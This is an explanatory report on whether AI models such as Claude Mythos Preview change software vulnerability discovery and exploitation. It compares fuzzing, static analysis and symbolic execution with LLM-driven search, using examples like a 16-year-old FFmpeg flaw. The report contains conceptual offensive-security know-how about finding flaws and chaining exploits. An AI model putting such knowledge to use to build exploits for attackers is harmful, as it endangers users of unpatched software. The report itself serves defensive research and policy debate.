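# Is AI vulnerability-hunting a step change? The evidence and the policy debate

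## What are people disagreeing about?

AI vulnerability-hunting is the use of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Programmers have used automated tools to find such flaws for decades. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from general release because of its skill at this work. Governments, banks and security researchers have argued ever since about whether such models continue earlier automated testing or break with it. The argument centres on the phrase "step change", which people use to mean different things.

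### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. For example, a phone app that displays pictures might read a picture's size from the start of the file and set aside that much memory before loading the rest. If the app doesn't check that this size is correct, ordinary photos will cause no trouble, but a file with more data than its stated size will spill over into memory where the app keeps other things. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here, it would be a picture whose extra data makes the phone carry out the sender's commands.

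While the app's maker does not know about the missing check, the flaw is a zero-day, a name that also covers flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. When the maker finds out, it writes a patch, meaning a correction to the code, and sends it to users as an update. From then on the flaw is an N-day: publicly known, but still open on every phone whose owner has not installed the update. N-days are in some ways the more dangerous kind, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, point out, because the patch itself shows an attacker where the mistake was. (Carlini and the other authors work for Anthropic.)

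Most flaws that become public receive a number on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the list has one record per vulnerability, so that security staff in different organisations know they are discussing the same one. The MITRE Corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship, according to NIST, the US standards agency, and authorised software makers and researchers in many countries also assign numbers. People on both sides of the debate count CVEs, but the list covers only flaws that somebody chose to disclose, so it is a poor guide to how many exist.

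Finding a flaw is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Whoever notices the missing check can report it to the maker, who will patch it, or can keep quiet and build the malicious picture. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that disclosing a flaw helps defenders repair the software but also gives attackers information. Some people had similar fears about large-scale fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. They thought it would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues concede that it did, but fuzzers then became a standard tool of defence. They expect language models to eventually become one too, after a transition that they say "may be tumultuous".

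### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a technical account published that day, Carlini and colleagues called it "a watershed moment for security". They reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. They wrote that this ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, without specific training. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic therefore withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it already had them.

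The company also said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gives selected organisations early access for defensive work. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

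Access was uneven. Mosk notes that firms from China and Russia could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Anthropic also offered the model to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, but this did not always go smoothly. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, says he signed a contract, waited for weeks and eventually accepted a scan that somebody else ran for him.

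Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. The new members include organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the original group had barely covered. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Since 6 October, Glasswing members have been moving into one of three access tiers in Anthropic's broader *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), through which security professionals can apply to use newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, for cyber work.

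### Three meanings of "step change"

In a Fox News interview in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model" and that other companies would follow. He and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had already called in the heads of the largest US banks at short notice, as Bloomberg first reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. By contrast, the security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, described the model as "a real but incremental step, one in a long line of incremental steps".

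These two statements conflict less than they seem to. Bessent was describing how powerful one model was, while Schneier and Raghavan were describing it as one step in a sequence, and added that the world "may see a few years of constant hacks". The debate involves three separate claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

One claim is that a language model's method of looking for flaws differs in kind from that of older tools. A fuzzer watches for crashes, and static analysis checks source code for known patterns of error without running it. A model can read the code and the programmer's comments, form a guess about what might go wrong, and then run the program to test the guess. Running old and new tools on the same code would test this claim, particularly by showing which tools find mistakes that cause no crash, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. But a new method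 doesn't necessarily find new kinds of flaw. Stenberg considers AI analysers "significantly better" than any traditional code analyser, but has yet to see one report a flaw of a novel kind. Carlini and colleagues likewise accept that Mythos Preview built its exploits from well-understood techniques, but reply that most human attackers do the same.

Another claim is that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend set by earlier AI models. Being much better than the last model is not enough to show this. If scores on some test double every four months, a model that arrives eight months after its predecessor will score four times as high with no break in the trend. Testing the claim requires results from a long run of models on the same tasks with similar computing budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the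 model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, which both sides could cite in their favor. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests the claim more directly by fitting a trend line to about fifteen sets of tests, and puts the model about seven months ahead of that line.

The remaining claim is that the risk of harm to real organisations rose suddenly. Test scores alone cannot establish this. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into well-defended systems. Better evidence would be the number of successful attacks, how long attackers take to exploit a newly published flaw, and how quickly users install patches. Mosk has begun to collect some of this evidence.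 He found that firms with access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more vulnerabilities after the launch, with no sign that attackers exploited the extra ones. But Anthropic was withholding the model from the general public throughout that period, so defenders had the better tool first, and his result cannot show what happens once attackers have it too.

People combine these claims in different ways. Stenberg accepts that AI tools outdo the older ones but calls the excitement over this particular model "primarily marketing", because its scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the flaws that were easy to find had gone. Schneier and Raghavan see no break in the trend, yet expect serious trouble for equipment that nobody can readily update, such as industrial machinery and connected household appliances.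 They warn that people overlook large changes that arrive in small steps. AI models from a month or a year earlier might have found the same flaws, but models from five years earlier could not. In TechTarget's *Claude Mythos Preview and the new rules of cybersecurity*, Alan Osborne, head of information security at the payments company Paysafe, grants "a step change in speed and autonomy" but denies that the model creates a new category of risk. He thinks a real crisis would need several failures at once, including slow patching.

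Someone can also consistently believe that AI capabilities have broken from the trend and doubt that harm will jump. A model can be far better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities, but its developer might keep it from most attackers, or defenders might use it to fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers can exploit them.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Each of these claims could be true of finding flaws but false of exploiting them. In the picture app example, discovery means noticing the missing check, and perhaps making a file that crashes the app to prove it is there. Security researchers call such a demonstration a proof of concept. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows that a bug is real and reachable, but not that an attacker could do any damage with it. To get from a crash to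 control of the phone, the attacker must decide exactly what the surplus data overwrites, and modern systems make that difficult, for instance by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory or changing it, so serious exploits tend to chain several flaws together.

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, to be far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview showed the same gap on some targets. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, it found memory flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit because the kernel has several layers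 of defence. It did build exploits that give someone with an ordinary user account full control of the machine. A model can also exploit a flaw it did not find, such as an N-day, which somebody else has already published.

The distinction affects who gains, because a software maker can add the missing check without building an exploit, whereas an attacker needs one. Cheng and colleagues, who also work for Anthropic, write that the model's skill at exploitation worried them most and was a main reason for the restricted release. Exploits also help defenders. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless because a standard protection should have blocked it. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the protection did not apply. Epoch AI adds that a model able to test its own findings this way reports fewer vulnerabilities that are not real.

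Much of the public argument conflates finding flaws with exploiting them. Anthropic announced a leap in both, and sceptics have often replied with evidence about finding alone. Stenberg's scan of curl looked for flaws and didn't test how well the model builds exploits. The same goes for a much-cited result from AISLE, a start-up whose own AI tool scans code for vulnerabilities, that small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AISLE's questions about exploits to asking how a lockpick might work without having anyone make one and try it on a door. AISLE's researchers accepted that building working exploits might require a model at Mythos Preview's level.

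For this reason, Epoch AI considers the advance in building exploits large and well supported but is unsure about the advance in discovery. Major software organisations disclosed far more serious vulnerabilities after the launch, but Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

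## What could automated tools find before language models?

How much language models add to finding flaws depends on what older tools could already find. By 2025 programmers could use static analysis, fuzzing and symbolic execution, which calculates what input would reach a given piece of code. These methods had found tens of thousands of flaws in widely used software, but each had large blind spots. Outside one unusual contest, people still wrote nearly all exploits.

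### Static analysis

Hassler, Görz and Lipp explain in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) that the simplest static analysers work much like a text search. Flawfinder, for example, flags every use of certain risky copying functions. In the picture app described earlier, it would flag the line that copies the picture into memory, but also every line that uses the same function safely. It would miss the flaw if the programmer had written their own copying function. More elaborate analysers, such as GitHub's CodeQL, build a database of facts about the program and search it for risky combinations, for example a number that comes from a file and later sets the length of a copy.

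A static analyser doesn't run the program, so it can examine code that rarely runs. Hassler and colleagues describe a flaw in the web language PHP that appears only on 32-bit computers. Their fuzzers ran on 64-bit machines and could not trigger it, but a static analyser can in principle check the code for both kinds of machine. Static analysis can also find mistakes that cause no crash, if somebody has written a rule for them. One example is a website that passes a visitor's text to its database as a command.

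The drawback is false positives, meaning reported vulnerabilities that are not real. An analyser often cannot determine whether a dangerous combination can occur. For example, another part of the picture app might already reject oversized files, in which case the missing check does no harm.

### Fuzzing and sanitizers

The simplest fuzzer takes a valid file, changes a few bytes at random, runs the program on the result, records any crash and starts again. In the review *Fuzzing* (2020), Godefroid, a Microsoft researcher who helped develop several of these methods, suggests changing only about one byte in a thousand, because programs immediately reject a file that is mostly garbage. This could work well on the picture app, because the stated size occupies a few particular bytes, and sooner or later the fuzzer will change them to give a size too small for the data that follows.

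The app might not crash, though, if the picture spills only a byte or two into neighbouring memory. Testers therefore build a version of the program with a sanitizer, a checker that reports illegal memory use as it happens. The fuzzer then finds more flaws and still produces almost no false positives, because each report comes from an error that occurred while the program was running.

But a sanitizer recognises only the errors its designers had in mind. If an app shows one person's private photos to another without making a memory error, a fuzzer looking for memory errors reports nothing. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) measured this weakness by planting 141,278 small faults in seven programs. The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the faulty code in 30.9% of cases but detected only 8.8% of the faults. Adding a sanitizer raised the detection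 rate to just 9.1%. Many of these faults would not have been vulnerabilities, and some had no effect, so the test makes fuzzers look worse at finding serious flaws than they are. Still, when the researchers examined undetected faults by hand, they found that most changed the program's behaviour and few could have caused a crash.

### One chance in 4.3 billion

Random changes also rarely satisfy a precise condition. Suppose the flaw is in the picture app's code for an unusual format, which the app recognises by checking that a 32-bit number in the file equals one particular value. A 32-bit number has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values, so at 1,000 random tries a second, passing the check takes about 50 days on average. If the file must pass two such checks at once, the average rises to 2^64 tries, or about 585 million years.

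*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) used the 32-bit case to explain why random testing leaves so much of a program untested. Testers can avoid the problem by starting from a sample file that already contains the right number, but they rarely have samples of every unusual feature.

Coverage-guided fuzzing reduces the problem by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. The best-known example is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the predecessor of AFL++. It works in a loop:

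1. AFL takes a file from a queue and changes it slightly.
2. It runs the program on the changed file. Small pieces of code, which AFL inserted when the program was built, record each jump from one block of the program to another.
3. If the file caused a jump that no earlier file had caused, or repeated one a markedly different number of times, AFL adds it to the queue. Otherwise it throws the file away.
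4. It saves any file that crashes the program, then returns to the queue.

This lets the fuzzer meet a difficult condition in stages. Zalewski, who wrote AFL, demonstrated this in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He started with a text file containing only the word "hello" and a program that expects JPEG pictures. The program rejected the file and AFL's altered versions of it. But when AFL happened to set the first byte to the value that begins every JPEG, the program ran slightly different code before rejecting the file. AFL kept that version, soon found the right second byte, and after about six hours on an eight-core computer had produced a valid but blank picture. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* reports that, on a different program, a fuzzer without this feedback reached 265 distinct jumps and AFL reached 2,597.

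But coverage feedback alone does not solve the 32-bit example. If the program compares the whole number in one operation, a file with three correct bytes out of four takes the same path as a file with none, so AFL can't detect that it is getting closer. Zalewski acknowledged that such all-or-nothing checks could stop AFL completely. Later developers found a way around some of them. AFL's *laf-intel instrumentation* describes an option that splits a large comparison into several smaller ones when the program is built. If the fuzzer can guess one byte at a time, it needs an average of 256 tries per byte, or about 1,024 for all four, instead of 4.3 billion. In practice it needs more, because it also has to find which bytes of the file matter.

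### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution finds inputs that trigger failures by solving equations instead of guessing. In an example from Godefroid, a program reads a number x, adds 3 and fails if the result is 13. The tool first runs the program with an ordinary value such as 0 and records the condition that avoided the failure, x + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses the condition and passes x + 3 = 13 to an equation solver, which returns x = 10. The tool uses 10 on the next run and reaches the failure. A random fuzzer would again need about 4.3 billion tries.

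Microsoft has used this method on a large scale since 2008, in a tool called SAGE that Godefroid helped build. According to his review, SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so static analysis and simpler fuzzers had already missed those bugs.

Symbolic execution struggles with large programs because each branch can double the number of possible routes, so thirty branches in a row can give more than a billion. The equations also become hard to solve when the program does complicated arithmetic or calls on the operating system. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) write in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that fuzzing scales but may not reach every path, while symbolic execution is precise but does not scale. Some tools combine the two, though in the tests by Hassler and colleagues, fuzzers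 with sophisticated additions often did worse than simpler ones. Symbolic execution only helps a tester reach more code, and the tester still needs a sanitizer or some other check to recognise that something has gone wrong there.

### What the tools found and missed

The largest public record comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page says that by May 2025 the service had helped people find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. In August 2023 the totals were 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs, according to a copy of the project's records on Ecosyste.ms. The vulnerability total rose by roughly 140 a month between those dates, so fuzzing was still finding new vulnerabilities years after the service began. These are Google's own counts, and they do not show how many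 of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

Serious flaws can also survive years of testing in OSS-Fuzz. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that one of its researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used media player component, in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but the tests ran only about 19% of GStreamer's code. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds its inputs to a particular part of the software, and people have usually had to write harnesses by hand. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for the encryption library OpenSSL.

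More harnesses would not have caught every flaw. GitHub's researcher mentions one that needs an input larger than two gigabytes, but AFL normally limits inputs to one megabyte. Another took 12 hours to trigger, and fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds. Flaws that depend on timing are also hard for fuzzers to find. Bajaj and colleagues describe one in the Linux kernel that survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing. It appeared only when two parts of the system happened to run in a particular order, and until then the fuzzer had no new coverage to guide it.

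Hassler and colleagues give the clearest comparison of fuzzers and static analysers as they stood by 2025. They ran 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on seven open-source programs into which other researchers had put back 112 known flaws. Each fuzzer had ten runs of 48 hours. AFL++ found 37 of the flaws, and all the fuzzers together found 43, so running more of them added little.

The five analysers together found only 12 flaws, and CodeQL found 8 of them. Two of the researchers reached these totals by reading the reports in the functions that contained the flaws, to check whether each report described the actual flaw. CodeQL had appeared to find 31, the most of any analyser, when the researchers counted any report of a similar type of error in the right function. Altogether the analysers produced more than 44,000 reports, far more than a small team of volunteers could read.

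The tools together therefore missed more than half of the flaws. The share missed in real software could be higher, because all 112 flaws had already been discovered and were probably easier to find than average. It could also be lower, because real projects can fuzz for years and adjust the tools to their own code. The study also covered only memory errors in C and C++. Shirai, Nourry and Kashiwa (2026) found in OSS-Fuzz data that results vary strongly between languages. Fuzzers took longer to detect bugs in Python, for instance.

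A language model that finds a flaw in heavily fuzzed software has done something fuzzers did not, but so did the GitHub researcher with GStreamer. Fuzzers and static analysers find largely different flaws, and any new method that looks in different places should find some that both have missed. To show that the new method is better overall, a comparison must also count the flaws the method misses.

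### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Machines also built exploits without human help before language models could. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each team entered a computer system that had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove they were real, and patch them, with no human help allowed during the final. According to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, 104 teams entered in 2014 and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

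Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. DARPA (2016) announced that the system would be the first machine to play in the hacking tournament at DEF CON, an annual security conference. Some of its methods already existed. Godefroid notes that all the top finalists used some form of fuzzing with symbolic execution.

The setting was highly artificial. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes a purpose-built network with no connection to the outside world. The organisers wrote small programs for the contest and deliberately put flaws in them. The programs ran on a special operating system with only seven basic services, such as reading input or setting aside memory, while Linux has hundreds. A Defense Department report at the time called the targets "a simplified version of the code used everywhere, every day". Hassler and colleagues also ran AFL++ and the static analysers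 on the contest programs, but considered those programs less realistic than their main set of flaws.

The contest is therefore evidence against any claim that automated exploitation began in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence that machines at the time of the contest could exploit ordinary software. A modern browser has millions of lines of code and several layers of defence, and symbolic execution works poorly on programs of that size.

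### Is fuzzing a good precedent?

People who expect language models to end up helping defenders, including Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, often point to fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues give no figures for how much fuzzing helped attackers at first and do not say who had feared that it would, so this part of the history rests on their brief account.

There is better evidence for what defenders did. Security researchers were already fuzzing heavily in 2006, when one of them published a new browser flaw every day for a month. Godefroid reports that Microsoft later made fuzzing compulsory wherever its products accept data from untrusted sources. Adoption elsewhere was less complete. Hassler and colleagues examined 57 of the most critical open-source projects and found that 29 used fuzzing, while 13 used neither fuzzing nor static analysis. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram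 (2026) call fuzzing "a vital part" of defence even with AI agents available. They argue that a fuzzer's reports are almost always real, and that most projects cannot afford to have a frontier model scan their code continuously. Both work for Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz and also develops AI security agents.

So the precedent shows that defenders can make good use of a tool that attackers also have, but not that the tool leaves attackers with little to exploit. Hassler and colleagues cite a Google list of zero-days used in real attacks. Of those from the past 12 years, 72% involved memory errors, the type of flaw that fuzzers are best at finding.

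The comparison with fuzzing is weakest for exploits. A fuzzer produces a file that crashes a program. The software's maker can use that file to reproduce the fault and check the repair, but an attacker still needs an exploit. AFL's technical paper says it is often unclear whether a crash is exploitable, so the tool gathers similar crashes for a person to review. Fuzzing made flaws easier for both sides to find but left attackers with the hard work of writing exploits. A model that also writes exploits would reduce that work, so the history of fuzzing is a poor guide to what such a model would do.

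Defenders also had a long time to adapt. Researchers published the first fuzzing study in 1990, 26 years before OSS-Fuzz began. Even then, some projects struggled to fix flaws as quickly as fuzzers found them. In August 2025, Michael Niedermayer told fellow developers of the video software FFmpeg, in *fuzzer and security issues*, that OSS-Fuzz had 57 unresolved reports about their code, including 17 vulnerabilities. New reports were arriving faster, some of them now from Google's AI, and handling them had helped delay FFmpeg's next release.

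## How does a language model look for bugs, and what does that add?

Unlike a fuzzer or a static analyser, a language model can try to work out what a piece of code is supposed to do and whether it does it. This reasoning alone produces many wrong answers, so most successful systems also run the program and check the model's guesses with sanitizers, debuggers and often fuzzers.

### Anthropic's search procedure

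Carlini and colleagues describe the scaffold they used with Mythos Preview, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around a model that let it work through a task in many steps. It is fairly simple:

1. The researchers put the software and its source code in a container, a closed environment with no connection to the internet or to other systems.
2. They ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
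3. They start a separate copy of the model on each file, beginning with the highest ratings, and ask it to find a vulnerability. Giving each copy a different file makes them less likely to report the same flaw hundreds of times.
4. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong.
5. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, often with a debugger, a standard tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory. If the test fails, it goes back to the code. It finishes by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a proof of concept.
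6. A final copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This removes flaws that are genuine but would affect almost nobody.

Human contractors then check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maker.

The model does the rating, guessing and filtering, but the testing depends on older tools. AddressSanitizer, one of the sanitizers that fuzzers use, provides the deciding evidence for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They sent Mozilla 112 flaws that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all proved real. They say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to check, so their published examples are mainly flaws that an older tool can confirm.

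Other flaws are harder to confirm. Bajaj and colleagues, at Arizona State University, found that most of the hypotheses their agents formed about Windows drivers were false, and used symbolic execution to discard many of them. Their agents also reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and ran a test for each, yet many were still false positives. In one case, an agent reported that one user could reach another user's data, but the application was meant to give both of them access to it. A sanitizer cannot rule out this kind of false positive, because whether the access is a flaw depends on what the application's owner intended.

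### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

Anthropic's best-known example is a flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths a block's edges, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but only if both are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to.

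Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, as a marker meaning that no slice has been recorded at that position yet. But the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535, the same as the marker. When FFmpeg processes a block in that slice and looks up a neighbouring position that has no block, the marker there matches the slice's number. FFmpeg then treats the missing block as real and writes outside the memory it has set aside.

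The marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers accepted the finding and thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

According to Anthropic, automated tests called fuzzers had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem. They never ran it with the number of slices needed to trigger the bug. Sample video files would not have helped, because ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame. A correctly formed video with 65,536 slices in a frame would need at least 65,536 blocks, or about 16.8 million pixels, twice as many as a 4K television picture.

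Coverage feedback would not have helped much either, since each extra slice runs the same code again. AFL does record when a file repeats a jump more often, but it puts all counts of 128 or more in one category. Once it has a file with a few hundred slices per frame, its feedback doesn't indicate that a file with thousands would be closer to the flaw.

Reading the code avoids this problem. A 16-bit table filled from a 32-bit counter is suspicious whatever the video contains, and the marker's value shows how many slices to try. Carlini and colleagues say the example points to a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier tools. The example is good evidence of a difference from fuzzers. But people had been reading this code for 16 years and had missed the flaw, so it also shows the value of a machine that can read every promising file closely.

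Mythos Preview did not find all its FFmpeg flaws by reading code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a report on a flaw in an audio decoder, credits the model with the discovery but says fuzzing triggered the crash.

### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues ran their procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network.

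The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers had to pay for every run because nobody knew in advance which would succeed. The cost of the successful run is therefore a poor guide to what finding a similar flaw would cost. Carlini and colleagues write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

A fairer estimate is up to $20,000 for one flaw of that importance. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average was at most $500 per finding, though most findings were less serious. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. These figures cover only the cost of running the model, not the pay of the researchers and contractors.

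### Models and fuzzers together

People who see AI vulnerability-hunting as a continuation of earlier tools can point to several years of systems that combined those tools with language models. In 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using models to write the harnesses that fuzzers need. The model drafts a harness, fixes errors that stop it from working, runs it, and sorts through any crashes. The fuzzer still finds the flaw, but the model's harness lets it test code it could not reach before.

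Google (2024) reported that by November 2024 these harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and revealed 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. Another was in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google explained that fuzzers can run every line of a function and still miss flaws that appear only under particular settings.

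Big Sleep, another Google project, gave the model a larger role. Google's team of vulnerability researchers (Google Project Zero, 2024) showed an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro a recent change to the database software SQLite and asked it to look for related problems. The agent read the code and tried a test, which failed because its copy of SQLite lacked a component. It then wrote a new test that used a different component and caused a crash.

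The flaw it found resembles the one in FFmpeg. SQLite used -1 as a special marker in a field that normally holds a column number, and one function mishandled the marker. Here too, an older kind of check confirmed the error. SQLite's developers had written a line of code that stops test versions of the program when the column number is out of range.

The researchers then ran AFL for 150 processor-hours without finding the same flaw. But AFL is poorly suited to database queries, and the harness that OSS-Fuzz used for SQLite left out the affected component. The researchers thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent. They called their results minor compared with the "dramatic step-change in effectiveness" that AFL had brought. In 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep, with help from Google's intelligence on attackers, had identified a critical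 SQLite flaw that attackers knew about and were about to use.

DARPA tested such combinations in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws on their own. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge had used programs written for the contest. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and spent an average of about $152 per completed task.

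Bajaj and colleagues say that the teams relied mainly on traditional techniques at first and used much more AI by the final. Even then, only $82,000 of the $359,000 that the finalists spent went on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The rest went on other computing.

### What each part contributes

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version of the system that came fourth in the final. Models read the code and list suspicious places, then write inputs meant to trigger a crash there. When an input fails, a fuzzer makes variations of it while the model works on its next attempt. A second fuzzer searches the program more broadly in the background.

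The system found 36 of 40 flaws from the contest, compared with 29 for the winning team. This comparison flatters it, because it used models released after the contest and the researchers told it which harness and sanitizer could reveal each flaw. It is more informative to see what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system:

| Part removed | Flaws found (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
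| Background fuzzer | 35 |
| Tools showing what the program does as it runs | 28 |
| Fuzzer that tests and varies the model's own inputs | 19 |

Broad fuzzing made the search faster but helped find only one more flaw. Testing the model's ideas mattered much more. The full system found nine of the 12 hardest flaws, but it found none of them without the fuzzer for the model's own inputs.

One of those nine needed a date with a leap second, an extra second that timekeepers occasionally add to a day. The program stored 60 entries for the seconds of a minute, numbered 0 to 59, and a leap second made it look for entry 60. But an earlier check rejected most leap seconds. When a tool showed the model that its inputs were not reaching the faulty code, the model tried past leap seconds until one passed the check. A random fuzzer would have been very unlikely to produce such a date, but the model also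 needed the tool to learn why its first attempts had failed.

Sheng and colleagues also used the system on current software. They list 41 new flaws in 19 projects, of which developers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23. The abstract gives different totals, 29 flaws in 12 projects. One flaw was in a text-conversion library. The existing harness tested only the standard conversion function, so the system wrote a harness for a variant labelled "safe" and confirmed the flaw within 12 minutes.

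In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much running the program helps. They gave seven models from Chinese developers 60 places in real programs and asked for an input that would reach each one. The models succeeded 19.3% of the time on average from reading the code alone, and 36.4% when a tool reported how close each attempt had come. They often reached the right function but could not work out the exact conditions the input had to meet.

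A fuzzer had already reached all 60 places, so those results don't show that models can go further than fuzzers. But in another test, Shi and colleagues let five models continue where 72 hours of fuzzing had stopped. In 12 hours per program, the models found 13 confirmed bugs in six of 11 programs.

Other systems in 2026 divided the work differently. In *OpenAnt* (2026), Korda and Evron, of the security company Knostic, use conventional static analysis to choose which code the model reads. They report that this cut OpenSSL from 15,232 functions to the 390 that the tool classified as reachable by outside input. But the model will never see a flaw in code that the static analysis wrongly excludes. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes agents that found a flaw more than 13 years old in the Chrome browser by reading its source code without running it. The Chrome team still uses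 fuzzing, which it considers especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the program.

### How AI analysers differ from older ones

Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has used both kinds of tool on the same code for years. He lists several things that AI analysers can do:

- notice that a comment describes one behaviour while the code does something else
- check code for platforms and settings on which his project cannot run its other analysers
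- recognise when the code misuses another project's library
- compare the code with the published rules of the internet protocols it implements
- explain a flaw clearly, and often suggest a patch, though usually an incomplete one

Some of these differences are matters of degree, since static analysers can also check code for other types of computer, and people can write rules for known misuses of a library. But it would be very hard to write rules for comparing code with an English comment or a protocol document.

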